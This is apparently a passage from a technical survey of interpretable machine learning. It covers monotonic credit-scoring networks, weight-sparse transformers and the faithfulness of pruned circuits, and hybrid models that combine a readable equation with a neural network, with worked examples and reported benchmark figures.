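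They also report that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reasons differed from NeuroDecision's in content or order. This figure is less informative than the reversed effect, because two models can produce different scores for different reasons and both sets of reasons can be accurate. Related attributes make such differences likely, as they do in additive models. In McBurnett and Turner's five pairs of coefficients for two closely related inputs, the first coefficient ranges from −0.07 to 0.10 and the second from 0.06 to 0.22, but their sum stays between 0.15 and 0.19. Two equally accurate monotonic networks could therefore give the same applicant different reasons.

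McBurnett and Turner group related attributes into concepts and give the concept as the reason. For example, they treat the number of satisfactory payments reported in the last three months and the number reported in the last 12 months as one concept. They require the score to be monotonic in the concepts but not in every attribute, which also lets them include more attributes in the model.

The third comparison, with XGBoost, used data on 45,000 customers of a European lender. The unconstrained XGBoost model raised some people's scores because their loan payments were high relative to their income. But XGBoost can also be trained with monotonic constraints, so this result supports using the constraint rather than using a neural network.

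### Accuracy in Equifax's tests

Equifax measures accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the European data, XGBoost reached 0.424 with 80 variables and NeuroDecision reached 0.421 with 30.

The UK tests compared NeuroDecision with lenders' existing logistic regression scorecards on 88,000 records of prime borrowers and 61,000 of subprime borrowers. The table gives Gini coefficients in percent for data left out of training, first from the same period as the training data and then from a later one.

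| Model | Prime, same period | Prime, later | Subprime, same period | Subprime, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scorecard | 56.20 | 55.80 | 31.50 | 32.86 |
| Unconstrained network | 55.15 | 55.40 | 30.41 | 31.05 |
| NeuroDecision | 56.38 | 56.49 | 34.19 | 30.45 |

The gains for prime borrowers are less than one point, and the networks started with 46 attributes while the scorecard had 19. For subprime borrowers, NeuroDecision was the best model in the same period and the worst in the later one. Equifax warns that the later subprime results may be unreliable, but they conflict with McBurnett and colleagues' statement that every unconstrained network they had compared with NeuroDecision fell behind it within a few months of deployment.

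Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes the six-month Spanish project, which ended in March 2022. The project ran in Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies can test financial products on real data under the supervision of a public authority, in this case the Bank of Spain. Sabadell, one of Spain's five largest banks, provided three years of data on pre-approved consumer loans, and the models predicted whether borrowers would default within 12 months.

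On data from a later period, XGBoost improved on logistic regression by 3.5%, monotonic XGBoost by 2.6%, NeuroDecision by 2.0%, an unconstrained neural network by 1.9% and a random forest by 1.3%. The monotonicity constraint reduced XGBoost's gain by about a quarter but did not reduce the neural network's. Equifax attributes the small gains partly to a strong logistic regression and to nearly linear effects in the most important variables.

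Equifax also estimated from a simulation that NeuroDecision would reduce the share of applicants refused by 25% while keeping risk within the bank's limits. For example, a bank that refused 20 of every 100 applicants would refuse 15 instead. This is a large effect for a 2% gain in predictive power.

Equifax quotes the Bank of Spain's conclusion that monotonic machine learning, as an alternative to logistic models, "can represent an advantage for financial entities". The conclusion applies to monotonic models in general, and monotonic XGBoost was more accurate than NeuroDecision in this test. Equifax also states that monotonic models always predicted better than logistic regression in this project and several others using lenders' data, but the later UK subprime result is an exception.

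Academic research supports the broader claim that monotonicity need not reduce accuracy in credit scoring. In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) compared four networks, not including NeuroDecision, on a public credit dataset from Kaggle, a data science competition site. The AUC was 79.5% for an unconstrained black-box network, 79.8% for a neural additive model, and 80.0% and 80.2% for two additive models with monotonic constraints.

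### When a longer delay counts for less

Chen and Ye mainly argue that it isn't enough to require each input to move the prediction in the right direction. The Kaggle data records how often each borrower paid 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late and at least 90 days late. A model can predict more risk as each count rises but still add less risk for a longer delay than for a shorter one.

Let x be the count that should matter more, y the count that should matter less, and f the predicted risk. Chen and Ye require, for any increase c,

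f(x + c, y) ≥ f(x, y + c)

with all other inputs fixed. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires this only when x and y start out equal. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires it from any starting point. The weak version suits recent and older missed payments, because a first old one may reasonably matter more than a tenth recent one. The strong version suits severity: an extra 90-day delay should always count for more than an extra 30-day delay.

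The neural additive model without constraints broke even the weak condition. Chen and Ye then trained one that satisfied it, with these contributions to predicted risk:

| Length of delay | No late payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower with one delay of each length has a total of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the shortest delay had lasted another month, the borrower would have two delays of 60–89 days (1.7) and one of at least 90 (1.7), so paying later would reduce the total to 3.4 and lower the predicted risk.

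The strong condition is hard to meet with separate curves, because every step on the curve for longer delays must be at least as large as every step on the curve for shorter ones. The second 60–89-day delay adds only 0.3, so no 30–59-day delay could add more. Chen and Ye prove that if the curve for longer delays becomes flat at any point, the curve for shorter ones must be flat everywhere. Curves for late payments tend to level off, since a fifth missed payment adds less information than the first.

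Their repair replaces the separate curves for the three delay counts with one joint function of all three, and keeps separate curves for the other inputs. The borrower's total is now 3.1 with one delay of each length and 3.2 after waiting, so waiting no longer helps. The repaired model was also the most accurate of the four networks, with an AUC of 80.2%.

The same fault appeared in an additive model trained on the COMPAS data on re-arrest. Under the weak condition, the model added 0.50 for one misdemeanour and one felony, but only 0.37 for two felonies. The repair changed these values to 0.53 and 0.54, while AUC stayed at about 72%. In an unconstrained additive model trained on records of 299 heart-failure patients, high blood pressure and diabetes raised predicted survival. Constraints removed the error and raised AUC from 89.8% to 90.6%. This is slight evidence that true constraints help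 when data is scarce, but with so few patients, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Chen and Ye enforce the conditions with penalties at a grid of points, and they acknowledge that they can't yet certify that the conditions hold between those points. This matters less for counts of late payments, which are whole numbers, so a lender can check every combination in a realistic range.

The objection also applies to NeuroDecision, because its path rule doesn't compare attributes with one another. One fix would be to make the three attributes the numbers of payments at least 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. If a payment then went from 30 to 60 days late, the second number would rise and the other two would stay the same, so a network that was monotonic in all three could never improve the score in response. Equifax already uses cumulative inputs like these for categories such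 as residential status.

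## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Monotonicity suits credit files because most inputs should move the prediction in a known direction. Tokens, the inputs to a language model, have no such direction, so researchers can restrict a transformer's internal connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is not zero. (A different Gao and colleagues surveyed interpretable language models.) The team wanted circuits small enough for a person to trace and found some. However, the models need far more computation than ordinary ones, and later work has questioned how well the circuits describe the models.

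### Why single units are hard to read

A unit in an ordinary language model often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small ReLU networks trained on artificial data can do this.

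For example, suppose two units have to store three features. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two stored numbers by that feature's direction and adds the products. If only A is active, the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. ReLU turns the negative results into zero, so the reading is exact. If A and B are both active, the stored numbers are 0.5 and 0.87, and A and B each read as 0.5 instead of 1. This error is an example of interference.

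Interference matters little when features are rare. If three features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active on 50% of inputs, two or more are active together on half of all inputs.

The first unit in the example responds to all three features, so its value alone doesn't show which one is present. Connections between features also become harder to interpret. A later unit that should respond only to A will have a weight of 1 on the first unit, so it also receives −0.5 whenever B appears. Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) see such unwanted connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it produces a single output.

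Real networks do contain a mixture of polysemantic units and units with one clear meaning. But *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the exact geometry of features in the small networks as much less likely to carry over to large ones.

The example also suggests why fewer connections might help. Reading the three features from three separate units takes three non-zero weights, one each. Reading them from two shared units takes five, one for A and two each for B and C. Separate storage is therefore better if units are plentiful and non-zero weights are scarce.

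### Earlier attempts

Researchers had tried milder forms of sparsity before. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), Wong, Santurkar and Madry fitted a sparse final layer to an ordinary deep network, so that each prediction used only a few of the network's learned features. The layers that computed those features stayed as opaque as before. They tested with human participants whether the sparse layer helped people predict the model's output, spot misleading correlations and explain mistakes.

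Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function so that strongly active units suppress weaker ones. The models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and in randomised, blinded tests, more of their units seemed to have a meaning people could recognise. But Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out that weakening a unit's other responses can hide them without removing them.

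### Training with few weights

Most of the OpenAI models have eight layers and a hidden state made up of 2,048 numbers, called residual channels. OpenAI trained the models on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger language models.

After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each table and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights in a table containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, the table becomes 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. Training still calculates an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero can become non-zero again if its update is large enough.

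All weights are kept at the start of training, and the number kept falls steadily over the first half. This gradual reduction, called annealing, produces substantially better models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. At that rate, a unit that reads 2,048 channels has about two non-zero incoming weights on average.

Gao and colleagues also allowed at most a quarter of the activation values at each point in the network to be non-zero. Some models kept one dense part, a table that scores each possible next token using only the current token. The table is easy to read, and it stores which tokens often follow each other so that the sparse weights don't have to.

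### From a model to a circuit

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines which operation can follow its name.

They define a circuit in terms of nodes and edges. A node is a single unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each task, a pruning program gives every node an on-off switch. It leaves the model's weights alone and trains the switches to minimise

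task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how strongly the program favours small circuits. A node that is switched off keeps a constant value, its average over the training data. This is mean ablation, and it removes the information the node carried about the particular input while leaving the rest of the network with a typical value. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes the program finds that reaches a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

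Gao and colleagues used 256 pruning runs to choose the settings for each combination of model and task. They also rescaled each pruned model's final logits to lower its loss.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main step uses an attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value at each position in the text. For each position, the head combines the values from that position and earlier ones, giving the most weight to those whose keys have the largest product with the position's query.

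The first feed-forward network (the small network that transforms each position separately) computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the query is a positive constant, so the head attends mostly to the opening mark and copies the second number from there. The model predicts a double mark if that number is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

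Gao and colleagues checked that the query was nearly constant. Replacing it with a fixed number raised the model's average loss per token on all its training data by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

The two units and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some nodes keep the same meaning across all the Python code, but others have other uses too. So the circuit explains how the model closes strings in this task, but not everything its nodes do.

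### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

In another task, the model has to finish a list with one closing bracket, or two if the list is nested inside another. One attention head marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the tokens so far. A second head compares this average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the model predicts two closing brackets.

Averaging is a flawed way of counting. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list is 20 tokens long, the average falls to 0.1 and the model should misclassify it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error by raising the average for a flat list.

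Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the unpruned model, and it made both mistakes. These results are better evidence than a low task loss, because the errors were predicted from the circuit and occurred on kinds of input that weren't used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This evidence covers only one circuit. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The third circuit, which identifies a variable's type, is only partly readable. One attention head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code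 assigns its value, and a second head then uses the name to look up the type.

### Smaller circuits and their cost

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

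Keeping more non-zero weights lowered the loss but made circuits larger. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowered the loss and made circuits smaller, which moved the whole Pareto frontier. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

The 16-fold comparison is between models with equal loss, so the disadvantage of the sparse models is the extra computing they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Scattered non-zero weights don't form solid blocks, so the processor must either multiply all the zeros or use its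 slower circuits. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built hardware could not close it.

They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed this as an open problem. Even if it were solved, people might not be able to understand a large model, because complex behaviour could require enormous circuits when each node is a single unit.

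### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models take too much compute to replace ordinary ones, so Gao and colleagues tried using them to explain ordinary models instead. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained ordinary model and connected the two at every layer with bridges. Each bridge has one map that translates the ordinary model's hidden state into the sparse model's and another that translates back.

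Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also uses mixed runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over from there. The output of these runs has to match the ordinary model's own prediction.

In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how the sparse model's node for the type of mark would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

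The tests show that a bridge can locate something in the ordinary model that controls the intended output, but not that the two models reach the output by the same steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example of a sparse copy that uses different steps from the original network. The original computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The copy's training data repeatedly included one example with three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The copy developed a unit that detected this example and produced all three answers at once, because this needed fewer active units. The copy's outputs were accurate, but the original network has no such unit.

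In this case, training the copy to match the original's slopes as well as its outputs removed the false unit. Olah presents this as a promising research direction, not a general solution.

### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

A pruned model is also an altered copy, so the same doubt applies to circuits in a sparse model. In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and repeated OpenAI's main experiments with three language tasks:

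- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when Rita went home, she"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him"
- ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

On the first two tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then looked for signs that the circuits misrepresented the models, and found four.

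Drori tested the pruning program on a nonsense version of the "he" or "she" task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model had learned this rule, but the program still found a circuit that gave the requested word a typical probability above 95%. This circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. Since pruning can find a mechanism the model doesn't have, the circuits it finds can't be relied on to show how the model works.

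This can happen partly because there are so many possible circuits. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30. A program that searches these combinations for a low loss may find one that works only because the program has removed all the other nodes.

Pruned circuits could also leave out important steps that the full model used. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the phrase to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were strongly active only on names.

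Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Labels given to these nodes by studying the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

Finally, some circuits responded to new inputs differently from the model. In the task with two names, Drori pruned using only pairs of opposite gender. On those pairs, matching the gender of the first name and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender both give the right answer. The two rules give different answers on same-gender pairs. The full model was right on 81% of those, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were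 wrong on almost every same-gender pair, which means they used the other rule.

Part of the problem may come from a step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Pruning shrinks the hidden state, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can then produce a confident prediction that they couldn't produce in the full model. When Drori held the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits became much larger. Their behaviour on same-gender pairs improved in one model but got worse in a smaller one.

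Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to their averages, which is called mean ablation. Mean ablation may give more faithful circuits, but even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" then needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, gives each supposedly irrelevant node the value it had on some other input, and their circuits don't fully pass it.

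Drori faults the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. The criticism weakens the 16-fold result, because that figure compares circuits found by the same kind of pruning. We won't know whether the advantage holds until someone repeats the comparison with a more faithful method. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the circuit correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model.

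### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single weight from a model, without pruning the rest, and recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed. They then used a language model to write up to 100 short programs based on those places, each describing when the weight matters. For example, one program returns true only when the current token is "import" or "from".

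To test a description, they restored the weight only at the positions where the description was true:

recovery = (L₀ − L_d) / (L₀ − L)

L is the complete model's loss, L₀ is the loss without the weight, and L_d is the loss with the weight restored only where the description holds. A description passes if restoring the weight where the description holds gives a recovery of at least 75%, and restoring it everywhere else instead gives at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out "always". The description "import or from" scored 100% and 0% for one weight in OpenAI's model.

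The table gives the share of non-zero feed-forward weights that passed. The last column includes only weights whose average score over ten further samples of text passed reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
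| Pythia-70m (ordinary) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the share of robustly interpretable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss were robustly interpretable. These results support weight-sparse training without relying on the method that Drori criticised.

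They also show that most of the remaining weights don't have a simple description of this kind, even in the sparsest model. The short programs mostly check one or two neighbouring tokens, so they would probably fail to describe, for example, a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but never changed the order of the four models.

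A description also shows when a weight matters but not what it does. One unit in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. These descriptions are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but they don't explain how the model then uses the number.

### Limiting active features instead of weights

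Superposition is also harder when only a few units can be active at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each feed-forward network has 8,192 units, but only the eight with the highest values stay active at each token. A language model described 100 of these units from the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to predict whether each unit would be active in other texts. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For units in an ordinary model of the same width, the figure was only 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from sparsity.

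When a narrower, ordinary network was trained to imitate one of the sparse networks, each of its units mixed about 150 of the sparse network's units. This directly shows superposition in a model of real language. To avoid superposition, the sparse network needed eight times as many units per layer as the ordinary network with the same loss.

In larger models, very wide layers take too much memory. The parity bottleneck layers of Mack and colleagues, used in the 1.3-billion-parameter model described earlier, solve this by calculating each feature's direction from its number instead of storing it. The direction has a plus or minus sign in each channel, depending on whether a chosen set of the number's binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A channel that uses the first and last digits gets a plus sign because both are ones, and a channel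 that uses the last two digits gets a minus sign because only one of them is. With 2,048 channels and a suitable choice of digits for each, the overlap between any two features is at most about 0.045, compared with 0.5 in the example with three features and two units.

The layer first scores one group of features, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then scores only the features related to them. All input to a feed-forward network must pass through the features that remain active. Unlike in Steerling-8B's concept layer, nobody assigns the features meanings in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one represents.

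Mack and colleagues compared these built-in features with those that sparse autoencoders found in ordinary models. A sparse autoencoder is applied to a trained model and rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. On three known tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits with the built-in features. But in a test of automatic descriptions, the built-in features scored 0.796, while two types of autoencoder scored 0.859 and 0.891, so designing sparsity into the model did not make individual features easier to describe.

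Training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for an ordinary model, far less than the estimate for weight-sparse models. However, the weights inside the feed-forward networks stay dense, and the bottlenecks don't cover attention. Adding bottlenecks before attention made the features harder to interpret.

### Starting from an ordinary model

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid training a sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a trained model's weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others.

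Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward tables in GPT-2 Small and then adjusted the remaining non-zero weights. The model's loss was 3.44, against 3.45 for a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The replacement used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the sparse training used 2.88 billion. Both models kept about a third of their weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely reduced its performance or even improved it, so pruning had not found the part the model depended on. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its tables.

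Attention can also be made sparse after a model has been trained. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a switch to every link between two positions in a text. Further training turns off as many links as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen limit. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% of the links remained, and the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits in the resulting models used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The method leaves the feed-forward networks dense.

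Looking for circuits in an ordinary model, without modifying it, takes the fewest resources. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. About 200 feed-forward units reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, making the circuit as small as one built from autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had mostly measured the output of a whole feed-forward network, which mixes its units together. Measuring the units before that mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller.

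Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's influence and kept the most influential units, instead of searching for a combination with a low loss. This makes the kind of false circuit that Drori found less likely. They also found small groups of units for the separate steps of a question about state capitals, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering those units. Ordinary units are therefore more useful for tracing a model's behaviour than one would expect from superposition alone. However, each unit still takes input from thousands of channels, so a person can see which 200 units matter but cannot follow the connections between them as they can in the quotation-mark circuit, which has nine edges.

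## A readable equation with a neural network added to it

The simplest hybrid model leaves the network unrestricted and adds its output to a readable equation:

prediction = readable equation + network output

In statistics, the equation is usually a regression, such as b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, or a sum of curves. In physics, it is often an equation of motion. The network supplies whatever the equation leaves out, such as interactions between inputs, the content of a photograph or an unmodelled force. The network is an openly declared version of the side channels found beside some concept layers.

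*Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) used such a model to predict the prices of 3,504 Airbnb apartments in Munich. The equation covered room type, beds, bedrooms, location and reviews, while networks processed the photographs, the written descriptions and combinations of the other inputs. According to the equation, a central location could raise the price to 140% of a typical apartment's, and a southern location could lower it to 60%. *deepregression* (2021), which describes software for building these models, reports that researchers have also used them in survival analysis and epidemiology.

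### Many splits with the same predictions

The Munich figures would mean little if a network had learned part of the effect of location. Nothing in ordinary training prevents this. Suppose the target is −1, 0 and 3 at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the model is a line plus a network. All of these splits fit exactly:

| Line | Network output at x = −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, 3 |
| x | 0, 0, 2 |
| −5x | −6, 0, 8 |
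| 2/3 + 2x | 1/3, −2/3, 1/3 |

For any line a + bx, a flexible network can produce the target minus a + bx. The predictions and the loss are then the same for every choice of a and b, so the data can't determine the slope. Someone who read the slope of −5 as the effect of x would conclude that x lowers the target, although the model's predictions rise with x.

The problem also occurs in practice. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, trained unconstrained models on artificial data whose true coefficients ranged from −2.5 to 2.5. In most settings, the typical error in the estimated coefficients was above 1.5, about as large as the coefficients themselves.

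### Projecting the network's output

Rügamer and colleagues remove from the network everything that the equation could express. Let X be a table with one row per case and one column per term in the equation, including a column of ones for the intercept. The part of any list of outputs that X can reproduce is its projection onto the columns of X, which for independent columns is given by the matrix

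P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

If U holds the features in the network's last hidden layer and γ their weights, the model becomes

prediction = Xw + (I − P)Uγ

Multiplying by I − P fits the equation's terms to the network's output by least squares and keeps only what is left over. With the three points above, it turns network outputs u₁, u₂ and u₃ into

(u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃)/6 × (1, −2, 1)

For every row of the table, u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃ equals 2, so the projected output is always 1/3, −2/3, 1/3, and the line must be 2/3 + 2x. Adding any a + bx to the network's output doesn't change the projected output, because (a − b) − 2a + (a + b) = 0. The projection removes any linear part from the network's output, so the split between the line and the network is unique.

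The resulting slope summarizes the data, so it can change when the data changes. The three targets all lie on the curve x² + 2x. Adding a fourth point from that curve, with x = 2 and a target of 8, changes the projected line to 1 + 3x. The slope rises from 2 to 3 even though the underlying relationship is the same.

Projection also protects the equation only from the networks it is applied to. Rügamer and colleagues apply it to networks that share inputs with the equation, and add the outputs of other networks directly. In the Munich model, the photographs go only to a network, so its output is added without projection. If a photograph shows how many bedrooms an apartment has, that network could still learn part of the effect of bedrooms.

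### When projection fails, and a cheaper version

If the equation has at least as many independent columns as there are cases, it can reproduce any network output, so the projection leaves zero. The same happens within a training batch, the small group of cases that a program processes together. For example, a line can pass through any two points with different values of x, so a network trained alongside a line in batches of two such points would contribute nothing.

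Projection within a batch also makes each prediction depend on the other cases, so the predicted price of one apartment would change with the apartments processed alongside it. Rügamer shows that the extra error shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, and that switching the projection off after training avoids the problem. Training is still slower, and the number of extra steps grows with the number of columns.

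Rügamer's alternative is to train the model without any constraint and project once at the end. Suppose training ends with the equation x and network outputs of 0, 0 and 2 at x = −1, 0 and 1. The best-fitting line through those outputs is 2/3 + x. Moving that line from the network to the equation changes the equation to 2/3 + 2x and leaves network outputs of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. The model's predictions stay the same, so the projection doesn't reduce accuracy.

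The full projection matrix would have a trillion entries for a million cases, but the program can avoid building it by going through the data in batches and adding up the totals it needs. For an equation with 20 columns, it stores a table of 400 numbers and one network output per case, and this takes little longer than making predictions for the whole dataset.

The table gives average squared errors on six public datasets for the larger of two network settings. The equation is a sum of curves.

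| Dataset | Equation alone | Network alone | Both, projected during training | Both, projected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 119 | 22 | 113 | 14 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
| Energy | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Projecting during training removed most of the benefit of having a network. Rügamer proves that when there are more cases than columns, the projected model can represent everything the unprojected one can, so the failure is in the training. Projecting after training instead made the hybrid about as accurate as the network alone, and more accurate on the airfoil data.

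On records of US flights from 1987 to 2008, projecting afterwards barely changed most of the equation's curves, but it increased the estimated effects of scheduled departure and arrival times on delays. The network had learned part of both effects, so anyone reading the original curves would have underestimated them.

If training uses a smoothness penalty to discourage wiggly curves, an ordinary projection ignores that penalty and moves too much from the network to the equation. Rügamer corrects this by applying the same penalty in the projection.

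### Keeping the learned part as small as possible

Physical equations are often incomplete in a known way. The textbook equation for a pendulum, for example, ignores friction. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, describe a method called APHYNITY for this situation. They write the rate of change of a system's state X as

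dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X)

F_p is the physical equation, with a few unknown parameters such as the pendulum's period, and F_a is a neural network. Among all the pairs that reproduce the observed motion, they look for the one with the smallest F_a, measured by its average squared size over the training data. The training program simulates the motion from its starting state and minimises

size of F_a + λ × (distance between simulated and observed motion)

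It raises λ for as long as the simulation misses the data, so fitting the data takes priority over keeping the network small.

A best split exists and is unique if the set of allowed equations is a Chebyshev set, meaning that every function has exactly one nearest member in the set. With squared distances, any closed convex set is a Chebyshev set. A set is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. The lines a + bx form a closed convex set, and the smallest network output for the three-point example is again 1/3, −2/3, 1/3. For a regression equation, the smallest network and the projected network are the same.

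The best split may not be unique when the set has gaps. Suppose the slope can only be 1 or 3. With an intercept of 2/3, the network's squared outputs add up to 8/3 for either slope, so the two splits are equally good.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems whose true parameters they knew. For the pendulum, they trained on 25 runs of 40 time steps each, with a little noise. The table gives forecast error as the logarithm of the squared error, so more negative is better. "Plain network" means a network trained without any attempt to keep it small.

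| Pendulum model | Forecast error | Parameter error | Squared size of network part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | −2.84 | – | – |
| Frictionless equation alone | −0.14 | 13.2% | – |
| Frictionless equation + plain network | −7.02 | 4.5% | 148 |
| Frictionless equation + APHYNITY | −7.86 | 4.0% | 132 |
| Full equation alone | −8.28 | 0.45% | – |
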